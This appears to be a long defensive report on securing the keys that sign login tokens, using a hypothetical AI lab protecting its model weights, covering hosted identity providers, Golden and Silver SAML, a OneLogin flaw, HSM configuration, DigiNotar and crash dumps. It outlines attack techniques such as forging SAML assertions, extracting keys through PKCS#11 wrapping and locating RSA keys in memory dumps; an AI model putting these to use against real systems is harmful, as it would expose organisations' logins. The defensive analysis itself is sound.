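| Who can cut it off | Vendor; the customer can only stop its own applications trusting it | Customer | Customer, once every application stops trusting it |

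If Larkfield learned that someone had stolen its vendor's signing key, it could remove the vendor from the trusted issuers in its cloud account within minutes. That would protect the weights from forged staff tokens, but it would also lock out every researcher, and Larkfield would have to do the same for email, payroll and every other system that trusts the vendor. Only the vendor could replace the key and let people log in again.

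### What the products allow

Microsoft's Entra ID uses different keys for different kinds of login. For SAML, it signs with a certificate unique to each application, according to Microsoft's *Advanced certificate signing options in a SAML token*. For OpenID Connect, it signs with a "global" key by default. Microsoft tells developers to fetch keys separately for each tenant, a customer's own area of a hosted service, because keys that tenants share today may become distinct later. So some customers evidently still share keys, which Microsoft rotates periodically but at no guaranteed interval.

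Okta, another large hosted provider, rotates its keys automatically. The schedule in Okta's *Key rotation* is four times a year, but it can change without notice. Customers who set up a custom authorization server, Okta's term for a separately configured token issuer, can manage that server's key rotation themselves.

Auth0, which Okta owns, gives the customer a button for rotating the key but, according to Auth0's *Accessing a Tenant's Private Key*, no way to view the private half. This is a good combination because the customer can replace a key it suspects is stolen without waiting for the vendor, and can't leak a key it never sees. But rotation alone doesn't stop someone who has stolen the key, because the previous key stays in the published key set, as Auth0's *Tenant Signing Key Rotation* explains, and relying parties will accept tokens signed with any key in that set.

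According to Ping Identity's *Key rotation policies*, its hosted service, PingOne, replaces keys every 90 days by default. From 2 March 2027, PingOne will sign tokens only with keys from a rotation policy, which suggests that Ping Identity is moving away from keys that customers manage by hand.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend using a signing key for at most 30 days if a hosted provider shares it among customers, three months if it serves one customer, and a year if an organisation runs its own system. Okta's and PingOne's schedules roughly meet the three-month limit but would be too slow for a shared key. Microsoft doesn't promise a rotation interval for Entra, so nobody outside the company can hold Entra to any of these limits.

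Keycloak is free identity provider software that organisations can install on their own servers. The customer then controls the key and has to do all the work of managing it. Łaskawiec (2026) compared Keycloak with the NIST draft in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* and found that automatic rotation of signing keys was still on the developers' to-do list. An organisation using Keycloak therefore needs its own reliable way to rotate keys. Rotation by hand is easy to put off, as Microsoft did with its consumer keys.

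Entra lets a customer upload a signing key for an application that needs custom information in its tokens. Microsoft's *Customize claims issued in the JSON web token (JWT) for enterprise applications* tells the customer to create a certificate, upload it with its private key, and make the application check tokens against that key. Azure AD B2C, which companies use to log in their own customers, also accepts uploaded keys and requires the private key. The customer can choose when to replace the key, but Microsoft has a copy, and the customer may have kept one too.

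For real control, the customer would need the hosted service to send each token to a signing device that the customer owns. Microsoft's upload options don't work this way. With such a device, the customer could log every signature and disconnect the service at any time. But if the device failed, nobody could log in, and an intruder at the vendor could still send it false tokens to sign.

### Customer-managed encryption keys are something else

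The "customer-managed keys" that cloud vendors often advertise are normally encryption keys. They control whether the vendor can read stored data but don't affect which tokens it signs.

*SAML Certificate Security* (Rogers, 2020), written by a then senior security director at Okta, explains that the company creates an encryption key for each customer to encrypt that customer's data, including the SAML signing certificate. A master key, protected by Amazon's key management service and a hardware security module, encrypts each customer's key, so a thief who copied only the database could not use the encrypted data.

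But the service has to decrypt a signing key before using it, unless the signing happens inside hardware, and Rogers mentions hardware only for the master key. His conclusion that no system or employee has access to the private key material therefore seems too strong. Okta's other precautions matter more against someone who gets into the running service. It blocked outbound connections that started in its production systems, logged access to customers' keys, and alerted its security team to abnormal access.

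If Larkfield managed the master key in a system like this, it could withdraw the key to stop the vendor from decrypting the signing key again. But the vendor could sign a false token before the withdrawal, and a thief who already had an unencrypted copy of the signing key could still use it afterward.

### How thieves took keys from AD FS

The main evidence against running your own identity provider comes from Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), the Microsoft software from which the SolarWinds attackers stole keys. *Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017) described the technique three years before that campaign came to light. Reiner worked at CyberArk, which sells protection for privileged accounts.

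In the attacked setup, AD FS signed identity tokens for everyone in the company with a key kept in the personal certificate store of the Windows account that ran the service. Anyone who controlled that account could export the key, even without being a domain administrator, the role with full control of a company's Windows network.

Reiner then forged a SAML assertion and exchanged it for temporary access to Amazon's cloud, in a role he had chosen. Amazon refused assertions more than five minutes old, but a forger can write a new one at any time. He stressed that the attack exploited no flaw in SAML, AD FS or Amazon's service, so there was nothing to patch. He advised organisations to watch the service account more closely and, if possible, replace the key automatically at regular intervals.

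According to Semperis (2024), an identity security company, the SolarWinds attackers got in through Orion, a product that companies used to monitor and manage their own systems. When a company runs its identity provider on its ordinary network, the key's safety depends on the monitoring tools, backup software and administrators that the rest of the company uses. The company may have no reason to think of a monitoring tool as part of its login system.

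After SolarWinds, CISA encouraged organisations with both local and cloud identity systems to move SAML logins to a cloud service such as Entra. That takes the signing key out of AD FS, but only a complete move removes the danger from a stolen AD FS key. Many organisations connect their applications to Entra but still have Entra accept logins from AD FS, an arrangement Microsoft calls SAML chaining. Anyone who steals the AD FS key can then forge a token for Entra, which will issue genuine tokens for the applications.

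In *Advanced AD to Entra ID lateral movement techniques*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Mollema (2025) explains that a stolen AD FS key isn't confined to one domain. If a company has connected several domains to Entra, a theft in one can affect users in the others. As a partial remedy, Entra administrators can choose to ignore any claim of multi-factor authentication in a token from AD FS, and they should do so if they have to keep the connection.

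None of this proves that self-hosting must fail. Wavestone's *Decoding cyberark's “golden SAML” attack* excludes systems that use hardware security modules from the attack. The AD FS thefts are good evidence against keeping an exportable key on a busy corporate network. They are weaker evidence against a small, isolated identity provider whose key never leaves hardware, although an intruder might still use that hardware to sign tokens.

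### Uploaded certificates bring the problem back

In February 2024, Semperis researchers Tomer Nahum and Eric Woodruff showed that a company could leave AD FS and still lose its signing keys to the same kind of attack. They called their version Silver SAML. Entra normally creates its own certificates for SAML signing, and nobody can export their private keys. But customers may upload certificates made elsewhere, and anyone who gets an uploaded certificate's private key can forge a SAML response for the application that trusts it.

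The companies Semperis had observed were careless with these files. Some made certificates on ordinary workstations or web servers and left the private keys there, where anyone with sufficient access could export them. Others sent the key files and their passwords to colleagues over Teams or Slack. At Larkfield, this would make the whole chat archive another place where someone could steal a key and use it to reach the weights.

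The companies' reasons for uploading certificates were mostly mistaken. Some thought Entra's self-signed certificates were less secure because no recognised certificate authority vouches for them. Others wanted to be able to revoke a certificate through an authority, or were applying their general certificate policy. These concerns are sensible for websites, but in SAML an administrator tells the application exactly which certificate to trust, and most applications ignore both the authority and its revocation lists. Some companies wanted a certificate that lasted longer than Entra's default, and didn't realise that Entra could issue one.

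Semperis knew of no attacks that used the method and rated the risk as moderate, or severe if the method gave access to a business-critical system. Woodruff told Dark Reading that an attacker could use it to get into applications but not into Entra itself (*Echoes of SolarWinds in New 'Silver SAML' Attack Technique*). That limit offers little protection to a lab whose weight store is one of those applications.

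Semperis recommends using only certificates that Entra generates, limiting who owns applications in Entra, and investigating any signing key change made well before the old key expires. In Semperis' *Don't Fall Victim to Silver SAML*, Woodruff blames the way businesses handle certificates and says identity providers aren't doing anything wrong. This understates the providers' responsibility, since they could at least warn administrators who upload a private key that copies may exist elsewhere.

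### What can go wrong at a hosted provider

Hosted providers also lose keys, as Microsoft did before the 2023 email thefts. A flaw at OneLogin, a smaller identity provider, exposed customers in a different way.

According to SpecterOps' *OneLogin, Many Issues* (2025), a researcher at the security firm opened a free trial account and installed OneLogin's connector, a program that links a company's Windows user directory to the hosted service. The connector can sign a token that identifies a user, and OneLogin then logs that user in. OneLogin sent the connector the key for signing these tokens, along with other settings. Anyone who had the connector's own access token could request the same settings and get the key.

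At first, the researcher could impersonate only the made-up user in his own trial. But the settings also named a cloud storage area for the connector's logs that didn't exist, and he registered the name himself. In February 2025, log files from another OneLogin customer began to arrive there, containing details of its users and a valid access token. He used the token to obtain the customer's signing key, which would have let him log in as any of its users and open any application assigned to them.

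He had first reported the problem on 9 December 2024. OneLogin's support staff told him to follow progress through his account manager, although he wasn't a customer and had no account manager. They closed the case twice. He reached the security team on 25 February, after writing to an employee on LinkedIn, and OneLogin didn't tell him until 9 June that it had fixed the flaw.

OneLogin gave its customers a milder account, saying that the attack required administrative access to a customer's own systems and that the data came from one inactive account with no active production configuration. The first claim fits an attacker who takes the access token from a connector's server, but not SpecterOps' description of the second customer, whose token arrived in a log file without anyone breaking in. SpecterOps also describes that customer's account as a production account. OneLogin's encryption changes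 hadn't been independently tested when SpecterOps published its findings. Neither company reported malicious use of the flaw.

Larkfield could have done little about this except restrict access to the connector. It wouldn't have known that the vendor gave out signing keys, and it couldn't have fixed the vendor's interface. A customer that asks only whether the vendor stores its keys in hardware may also miss a key like this one, which OneLogin deliberately sent to software outside its service.

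### Specialists against concentration

The main argument for letting the identity provider hold the key is staffing. A large provider can employ people solely to run signing systems and monitor them overnight, and it can spread the cost of secure hardware over many customers. Most companies can't match that, and the AD FS thefts show that signing keys can be stolen when a busy IT department has to look after them alongside its other work.

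The case against letting the provider hold the key is that one theft can expose many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an identity provider, and each has a 2 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year. On average, 20 companies will be exposed each year. Now suppose they all use one hosted provider with a single shared key and a 0.5 per cent chance of having it stolen. The average falls to five exposed companies a year, but all 1,000 are exposed in any year the key is stolen, and none in the other years.

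On these figures, each company is four times safer with the hosted provider. But the 0.5 per cent can't be treated as fixed, because spies will work much harder for a key that gives access to 1,000 companies than for one company's key. The thieves also choose which companies to attack, as the group with Microsoft's key did. A regional furniture business could reasonably hope to be ignored, but a frontier AI lab would be among the first targets.

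Using a separate key for each customer reduces the concentration of risk. Someone who copies one key can sign tokens only for that customer, but someone who takes over the system that uses all the keys may still be able to sign for everyone.

Customers of a hosted service also see less of how the signing key is handled. In their example of how to divide responsibilities, Galluzzo and Regenscheid assign signing, hardware security modules and infrastructure logs to the provider, while the customer sets up multi-factor authentication, sessions and access rules. Larkfield can make its login policy as strict as it likes and still not know how many of the vendor's engineers can use the signing key. If it ran the system itself, it could count the people with access, as it did when it found that seventeen people could obtain its main cluster's key. That number was higher than Larkfield expected,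 which is also a fair argument for using a hosted service.

### When to host and when to self-host

Hosting is the better choice for a lab that can't staff an identity system around the clock, if the vendor gives it a separate key, useful logs and a way to force a rotation. It also suits email, payroll and the many other applications where a forged login would be harmful but wouldn't expose the weights. The lab should let the vendor generate the keys rather than upload its own.

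Self-hosting makes more sense for a small system with few users and very high stakes. Larkfield might run a separate identity provider for the forty or so people who handle weights, with its own administrators and hardware, away from the corporate network. It could keep its hosted provider for everything else. The lab would need at least two people who could repair the system at any hour, because an outage would stop work on the weights. If it can't spare them, the isolated system will probably be neglected, which is what made AD FS such an easy target.

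The separation is also easy to undo by accident. Larkfield might let the new identity provider accept logins from the hosted one so that people don't have to carry a second security key. That would create the same kind of chain that connects AD FS to Entra, and anyone with the hosted vendor's signing key could again reach the weights.

### What to put in the contract

The NIST draft is voluntary unless a policy or a binding agreement, such as a contract, makes it compulsory. A customer that wants the draft's protections from a commercial vendor should therefore write them into the contract.

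Larkfield should ask for a signing key that is used for no other customer and is stored in a hardware security module. The vendor should state which roles can use the key or receive a backup of it, and promise not to send any signing key to a connector or test system without the lab's consent. Galluzzo and Regenscheid already want providers to document who may receive backup keys and to review that list regularly.

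The contract needs to set a maximum usage period for each key and a deadline for emergency rotation. The deadline should be specific, such as "within four hours of a request" rather than "promptly." It should cover removing the old public key as well as starting to use the new one, since Auth0's documentation shows that those can be separate events. If the vendor can change its rotation schedule without notice, as Okta reserves the right to do, Larkfield should ask for notice.

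The vendor should also supply a record of every token it issues to Larkfield's users, in a form the lab's software can read and without charging for a premium licence. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require providers to give federal customers information about their token logs, but a private lab has no automatic right to that information. Rogers suggested that Okta's customers compare Okta's log with the logins their applications record, which is impossible if the vendor's record is incomplete or arrives a month late.

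If the vendor suspects that someone has stolen or misused a key, it should have to tell Larkfield within a fixed number of hours, even if it is still investigating. It should also have to promptly correct anything it told Larkfield that turns out to be wrong, which Microsoft failed to do for its customers after the 2023 theft. OneLogin's case suggests that the contract should also require a security contact who will handle reports from people who aren't customers.

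A small lab may not have the bargaining power to get the terms it wants from a company the size of Microsoft. It can still compare vendors' standard terms and documentation before buying, and keep any vendor that won't agree to the terms it wants away from the weight store.

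## Holding keys in hardware and controlling what they sign

Larkfield wants its identity vendor to keep the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), and NIST's draft calls for these devices in some identity systems. An HSM lets software use a key without holding the key itself, but the protection depends on how the owner configures the device and who can request signatures from it.

### How the device works

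Suppose Larkfield's platform team wants to protect the main cluster's key this way. It should have the module generate a new key pair rather than load the existing key, because a copy of that key is already in the backup archive. The module takes random numbers from its own hardware, computes the two keys and keeps the private one. It returns the public key, which the team publishes in the cluster's key set, and a handle that software uses to refer to the private key.

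To sign a token, the cluster's software writes the header and claims and computes their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. It then logs in to the module and sends the hash and the key's handle. The module checks that this user may sign with this key, then computes and returns the signature. With a common type of hash, the module receives only 32 bytes, so it can't determine whether the token is for a training program or an administrator.

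Modules also separate administrators from users. An administrator sets up the module, creates user accounts and makes the rules for keys, but can't sign with the keys. A user account, which usually belongs to software, can sign but can't change the rules. This separation gives little protection if one administrator can reset a user's password and then log in as that user, so Larkfield should require two administrators for password resets.

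The module encrypts backups of its keys so that only another module set up by the same owner can decrypt them. Owners commonly divide the right to restore a backup among smartcards so that, for example, any three of five cardholders can do it together. After the move, Larkfield's nightly archive would contain no keys that its eleven readers could use, but the six engineers who can log in to the servers could still get the module to sign.

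The lab may not need a backup of this key. Losing an encryption key means losing the data it protects, but Larkfield can replace a lost signing key with a new one. If it keeps a spare key in a second module and has already published its public half, the cluster can switch to the spare immediately.

### How a "non-exportable" key gets out

Most software communicates with HSMs through a standard interface called PKCS#11, in which each key has yes-or-no settings called attributes. If a key is "sensitive", the module won't reveal it in readable form. If it is "extractable", the module may export it after encrypting it with another key, which is known as wrapping. A key that is both sensitive and extractable leaves the module only in encrypted form, but an intruder who controls the user account may be able to load their own wrapping key, have the module export the signing key encrypted with it,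 and decrypt the result elsewhere.

A second mistake is to let one key in the module both wrap other keys and decrypt ordinary data. The intruder doesn't need to bring a key to exploit this. They ask the module to wrap the signing key, then submit the result as an encrypted message to decrypt. The module returns the signing key in readable form, although each request on its own was within the rules. Researchers have published attacks like this since the early 2000s. A module that follows the standard faithfully can still be vulnerable, because the standard lets an owner give both rights to one key.

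The best defence is to make the signing key non-extractable when the module creates it, since PKCS#11 doesn't let anyone make it extractable later. The module also records whether a key has ever been extractable, so an auditor can distinguish a key that was never extractable from one that somebody copied before making it non-extractable. If the owner needs the key to be extractable, PKCS#11 can allow only keys that an administrator has marked as trusted to wrap it. The administrator then has to make sure that none of these wrapping keys can decrypt ordinary data.

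Correct attributes don't help if the module's own software is faulty. Bédrune and Campana tested one model of HSM for Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, and described the work in *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* (2019). According to Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), they found 14 vulnerabilities and worked with the vendor to fix them.

CERT-EU (2019), the security response team for EU institutions, explained that the attack began with calls to the PKCS#11 driver on the host computer. The researchers overrode the module's access controls, installed firmware that the vendor had not signed, and copied out every secret. The vendor, Gemalto, confirmed that the product was its SafeNet ProtectServer and patched the flaws. But CERT-EU warned that a later update would not remove a backdoor already installed this way. An owner who suspects one should therefore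 replace the module and all the keys it held.

### What a FIPS certificate covers

The module that Bédrune and Campana broke had a Level 3 certificate under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic devices and software. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, also has four levels, so "FIPS certified" means little unless the vendor also states the level. Level 1 requires no physical protection, so software on an ordinary computer can qualify, as the compliance company Konfirmity points out. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering, and separate roles for operators. At Level 3, the module must identify each operator individually and erase its secrets if someone opens its cover. A Level 4 module must detect an attempt to break in from any direction.

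A testing laboratory checks the module's physical security, design, interfaces, roles, firmware, key management and self-tests. For attacks outside those areas that have no testable requirements, the standard only requires the vendor to specify how the module mitigates them, according to an overview by atsec (2019), a testing laboratory.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) applies to a module used within a larger security system. The module's certificate doesn't cover the rest of that system, including the server that requests signatures and the people who know its password. It also doesn't show that Larkfield chose the right attributes for its keys. The certificate is decent evidence that a thief can't easily break into the module physically, but the 2019 findings show that a module can pass at Level 3 and still have serious software flaws.

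Buyers should also check whether a module's certificate is for FIPS 140-2 or FIPS 140-3. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026. Federal agencies may still buy and use modules on that list for existing systems.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates browsers worldwide trusted to identify websites. It kept its certificate authorities' keys in an HSM in a guarded room. To get in, staff used an electronic card, went through two interlocked doors, then passed a hand scan and entered a PIN. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the keys over the network without entering the room.

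*Black Tulip*, written for the security firm Fox-IT by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), reconstructs the break-in. On 17 June, the intruder got into two public web servers that were running outdated software. By 1 July, the intruder had gone through the office network and reached the certificate servers' network segment, which had no direct connection to the internet. The intruder compromised all eight certificate servers. One administrator's password was easy to crack.

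The HSM also required an employee to activate the key with a smartcard and PIN before it would sign anything. But several of the authorities automatically published signed lists of revoked certificates, so their keys had to be active all the time. The intruder began trying to sign certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July, without needing to copy a key.

Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates, 446 on one server and 85 on another. It could not verify the total because the servers' logs were stored on machines the intruder controlled, and somebody had deleted records from their databases. The HSM's logs might have established the total, but the HSM stored them only briefly and lost them whenever it was switched off. DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's recommendation to copy them to a separate server.

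DigiNotar discovered the fraud on 19 July, after staff repaired a broken daily test that compared issued certificates with office records. Some certificates had no matching record. The staff revoked those they could find, but the next morning the server issued another 124 that were copies of an earlier batch. By the end of July, the company believed it had the problem under control.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every Google site. From 4 August, attackers used it to intercept people's connections to Google, probably by corrupting the directory that translates web addresses into network addresses. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected network addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, though this count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected. On 28 August, a Gmail user posted a warning he had received from Chrome, which made an extra check on Google's certificates.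 DigiNotar's management software had no record of the certificate's serial number, so to revoke it the company had to create another certificate with the same number and revoke that one.

The intruder could have made near-copies of genuine certificates, so nobody could rely on any certificate the affected authorities had issued. The Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar in early September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could clear only one of its authorities, which served card payments in shops. DigiNotar said that authority's smartcard had been in a vault throughout the break-in.

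### Limiting what the key will sign

An identity provider can't lock its HSM's smartcard in a vault between signatures, because people log in all day. An intruder who controls the provider's signing server can therefore misuse the HSM as DigiNotar's intruder did, an attack called signing-oracle abuse. The provider has to limit what the HSM will sign and make misuse easier to notice.

One way to control what the HSM signs is to put a small signing service between it and the login servers, and have that service write the tokens. For example, a login server reports that Ana has logged in and wants to open payroll. The signing service looks up her account number, fills in the issuer and audience, takes the time from its own clock, and sends the token's hash to the HSM for signing. It never accepts finished claims from another machine. An intruder on a login server can no longer stockpile tokens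 with future start times, but can still report a login that never happened. Someone who takes over the signing service can sign anything. The service also adds another system that every login depends on, so it is worthwhile only if it is simpler and better guarded than the login servers.

European remote signing has a stronger control. Customers sign documents with keys that a provider keeps for them in an HSM, so a compromised provider could otherwise sign contracts its customers have never seen. To prevent this, a program called a signature activation module runs inside the tamper-protected hardware. Before it allows a signature, it checks a proof that ties together the customer's login, the customer's key and the hash of the document, so an intruder on the provider's other servers can't use the proof to sign a different document.

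Larkfield could do something similar for tokens that give access to the weights. A program inside the HSM would store the public keys for the physical security keys of researchers and the colleagues who approve their requests. The program would write the token itself and sign it only after the researcher and the approver had both used their security keys to approve that specific request. A forger could then no longer pose as both of them.

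The lab would need an HSM that can run a customer's own code, and someone to write and review that code. Researchers would have to touch a security key for each new token, and training programs would need a different kind of proof. The list of public keys would also need protection, because anyone who could add their own key to it could approve requests.

Rate limits are easier to implement. If forty researchers normally need 100 tokens a day between them, the signing service can stop at 300 and alert someone well before that. This limits how many tokens an intruder can collect, but one may be enough to do damage. The limit also lets an intruder easily lock everyone out by using up the day's allowance.

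A signature count can expose a forgery, though it can't block one. If the HSM counts 10,412 signatures in a day and the identity provider has logged 10,409 tokens, somebody needs to explain the other three. This work is tedious because most gaps will come from retries and failed requests. The HSM should send its count in a tamper-evident form to a system that the signing server's administrators can't edit. DigiNotar's daily test made a similar comparison, and it worked after somebody repaired it. But the comparison won't reveal forged tokens if an intruder gets them into the log as ordinary logins.

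### Splitting the key between servers

Threshold signing divides a private key into shares and gives each share to a different server. Under a two-of-three scheme, any two servers can produce a signature together, but one alone can't. The servers never assemble the whole key. Relying parties receive an ordinary signature, so they don't have to change anything.

The idea is easiest to see with RSA, a common signature algorithm. The signer turns the hash into a number *m* and computes the signature *s* from the private number *d* and the public number *n*. If *d* is the sum of two shares, each server can do its part separately:

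```
one signer:    s = m^d mod n

two servers:   d  = d1 + d2
               s1 = m^d1 mod n
               s2 = m^d2 mod n
               s  = s1 × s2 mod n  =  m^(d1 + d2) mod n
```

This version needs both servers every time, and two-of-three schemes make the shares in a more complicated way. The elliptic-curve algorithm in Ana's token is harder to split because its formula divides by a secret random number. The servers have to do that division together without any of them learning the number, which takes more messages.

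With threshold signing, a thief who steals one share of the key, perhaps from a backup, can't sign anything with it. Threshold signing also helps against misuse, but only if each signing server checks requests independently. If all three sign whatever a login server sends them, an intruder on the login server can get a valid signature without attacking the signing servers. The signing servers also need different administrators and, ideally, different software, or the same flaw could compromise them all.

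To split the key, the lab would have to run three systems, wait for messages between them at each signature, and stop issuing tokens if two of them failed. Many HSMs can't take part in these schemes, so some shares might end up in ordinary server memory. For staff logins in general, one HSM behind a signing service that strictly controls what gets signed is probably a better use of effort. Splitting the key makes more sense for the small number of tokens that give access to the weights.

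### Sizing for 20,000 tokens a second

Large identity providers may hesitate to use HSMs because of their limited signing speed. Suppose a provider issues 20,000 tokens a second at its busiest, wants to load each module to no more than 70 per cent, and wants either of its two sites to be able to carry the full load alone. Vendors advertise roughly 10,000 RSA signatures a second with 2,048-bit keys for their fast network modules, and about 1,000 for basic ones.

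| | Fast modules (10,000 a second) | Basic modules (1,000 a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the peak | 20,000 ÷ 7,000, so 3 | 20,000 ÷ 700, so 29 |
| At two sites | 6 | 58 |
| With one spare at each site | 8 | 60 |

Eight modules are affordable for a company of that size. Sixty would be a nuisance to maintain, and each would hold a copy of the key. Running checks inside the modules also increases the number needed: if the checks halved the speed of the fast modules, the provider would need 14 instead of eight. It should test with its own algorithm and software before buying, because advertised rates usually assume many simultaneous requests. New algorithms will change the figures again. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) sets a goal of moving critical products to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, by 2029.

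A lab needs far less capacity. If Larkfield's main cluster runs 30,000 programs and each needs a new token every hour, the average is a little over eight signatures a second. If all the programs restarted within the same minute, the rate would be 500 a second, which one basic module could handle. Speed is therefore not a good reason for Larkfield to keep this key in software.

### Modules inside servers and encrypted virtual machines

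A provider can also move the protection closer to the signing software. Some servers now contain a small HSM, which avoids a network request for each signature. A confidential virtual machine protects the whole signing program instead. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so the people and software running the physical server can't read it. The processor also signs a report, called an attestation, of which software has started, and a key store can check this report before it releases a key.

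| | Network HSM | Module inside the server | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the key is during signing | In a separate device | In a chip in the server | In encrypted memory, unless an HSM does the signing |
| What an intruder in the signing software can do | Request signatures | Request signatures | Request signatures and copy any key held there |
| Main practical cost | Network delay and limited speed | A module to manage in every server | Reliance on the processor maker's design |

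Microsoft has built its own module, Azure Integrated HSM, into its Azure cloud service and credits it with "eliminating latency and exposure risk". Signing inside the server saves time, but it does not eliminate exposure risk, because an intruder on the server can still ask the module to sign. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the company has also published firmware, drivers and other software for the module. That lets outsiders look for flaws like those Bédrune and Campana found.

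In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on confidential virtual machines. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. The attack worked on current Intel and AMD systems with DDR5 memory. Two related attacks from the same period, Battering RAM and WireTap, used similar devices on the older DDR4 memory.

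This attack requires physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against it. A spy agency might still get that access by bribing a technician or tampering with a server during delivery. TEE.fail could also extract the keys that processors use to sign their attestations. With one of those keys, an attacker could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine confidential machine and ask the key store for the token-signing key. The key store should therefore also check that the request comes from one of the owner's servers.

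### What Microsoft has changed

Since the 2023 theft, Microsoft has moved its signing keys into this kind of hardware as part of a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In September 2024, it announced that its consumer identity provider and Entra now generated, stored and automatically rotated their token-signing keys with Azure Managed HSM. The announcement, quoted in TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, covered Microsoft's public cloud and its US government clouds.

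By April 2025, Microsoft had moved the consumer provider's signing service to confidential virtual machines and had started moving Entra's. It had also added protections in response to attacks staged by its own testers. According to the November 2025 figures, about 95 per cent of Entra's signing machines used confidential computing, and Microsoft rated its work on signing keys as "significant progress" rather than complete.

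The summary of the July 2026 report has no newer figure for the signing machines. In it, Microsoft says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress, but doesn't say which group includes signing keys. The accompanying announcement reports 98.7 per cent for "cross-boundary credential isolation", but that figure isn't an update to the 95 per cent because it concerns credentials that could help an intruder move from one environment to another.

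The 95 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the machines share keys. If the remaining 5 per cent can use the same keys, an intruder needs to get into only one machine in that 5 per cent.

Microsoft's announcement covers generating, storing and rotating keys in HSMs but doesn't specify whether signing also happens there. If the key enters a virtual machine to sign, its safety depends on the machine's encrypted memory, so attacks like TEE.fail matter a great deal. If the HSM does the signing, the virtual machine protects only the software that chooses what to sign.

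Microsoft says the changes help against the methods it suspects the hackers used in 2023. That is plausible for any method that involved copying the key out of the signing system. But because nobody knows how the 2016 key was stolen, Microsoft can't show that the new system would have prevented the theft.

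## Keeping keys out of crash dumps and debugging systems

Larkfield's package repository signs its users' tokens with a key held in software, so the key is in the server's memory while the program runs. If the program crashes, the operating system may save that memory as a crash dump for engineers, who may then share it without knowing that it contains the key. Microsoft once thought its consumer key had leaked this way, though it never found such a dump.

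### From the key file to a laptop

Suppose the repository crashes. The program had read the key into memory from a file on the server's disk when it started. The operating system writes the program's memory to a dump in a crash folder, and a collection program uploads the dump to a central crash server. An engineer opens it in a debugger, which needs symbols, the files that map memory addresses to function names. A symbol server normally just supplies those files, but some teams use a service that takes the whole dump and returns a readable report. The engineer still can't find the fault, so she attaches the dump to a support ticket with the software's maker and downloads a copy to her laptop.

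| Where the key is | Who gains access | What could stop it getting there |
|---|---|---|
| File on the server | Server administrators and readers of backups | Generating the key in hardware |
| Memory of the web-facing program | Anyone who exploits a flaw in that program | A separate signing process |
| Crash folder | Anyone who can read the server's disk or its backups | Turning dumps off, or leaving the key's memory out of them |
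| Central crash server | Every engineer who investigates crashes | No network route from the signing server |
| Symbol service | The people who run it | Analysing the dump inside production |
| Support ticket | The software maker's staff and contractors | Sending a text report instead of the dump |
| Engineer's laptop | The engineer, and any malware on the laptop | Blocking downloads from the analysis machine |

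Agarwal, a security researcher, has demonstrated part of this path with wolfSSL, a cryptographic library. *Shall Destroy, Did Not* showed that one of the library's signing functions released a 50,176-byte block of memory without erasing the private key data inside. wolfSSL's developers argued that an attacker would need another vulnerability to extract the data. Agarwal replied in *ML-DSA Forgery, Part 2* that an unrelated crash would be enough, because Linux's default crash collector saves the memory. Agarwal also recovered a key from a dump away from the server. The developers fixed the function in April 2026.

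The contents of memory can also end up in storage without a crash. The security vendor Corgea lists swap space (disk space a computer uses when it runs short of memory), virtual machine snapshots, and the debugging files that some systems produce when memory runs out.

### Why keys are easy to find in memory

Anyone searching a crash dump for a signing key can use the public key to find it, even if the dump runs to gigabytes, because the identity provider publishes the public key. With RSA, the public number *n* is the product of two secret primes, so the searcher can test whether each block of the right length in the dump divides *n* exactly. For a 2,048-bit key, each prime is 128 bytes long. A gigabyte has about a billion places where one could start, and an ordinary computer can test them all in an hour or so. Finding one prime is enough, since dividing *n* by it gives the other.

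An elliptic-curve private key like the one that signed Ana's token is 32 random-looking bytes. Someone searching a dump can still identify it by computing each candidate's public key and comparing it with the published one.

Other methods are faster. Programs often keep an RSA key in a standard layout that starts with recognisable bytes and includes *n*, so a search for *n* can lead straight to the private key. A searcher who knows the program can also follow its data structures. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) describes this for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The method maps the memory blocks the program has reserved and the pointers between them. In OpenSSH, a known chain of pointers leads from the main connection record to the encryption keys.

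Programmers can overwrite a key in memory after using it, but they often miss a copy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48025* (June 2026) reported that nebula-mesh, a program that runs a certificate authority, left its decrypted private key in memory for minutes or hours after signing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53604* (July 2026) described another part of the same program that never erased the key, whether its work succeeded or failed.

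A crash makes this worse because the code that erases the key may never run. *Breaking the Illusion*, a 2026 Black Hat talk, describes an experiment in which researchers forced an SSH server to crash during a session and found that its keys stayed in memory. Crash-reporting tools made further copies, and so did the operating system, which saves the processor's registers in its own memory when it switches between tasks. A program can't erase the operating system's copy.

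Software designed to guard secrets can also expose them in memory dumps. *Keep your memory dump shut (2024)* tested password managers by dumping their memory in six situations, and only three of the standalone products never exposed a readable password.

### Heartbleed and the Cloudflare challenge

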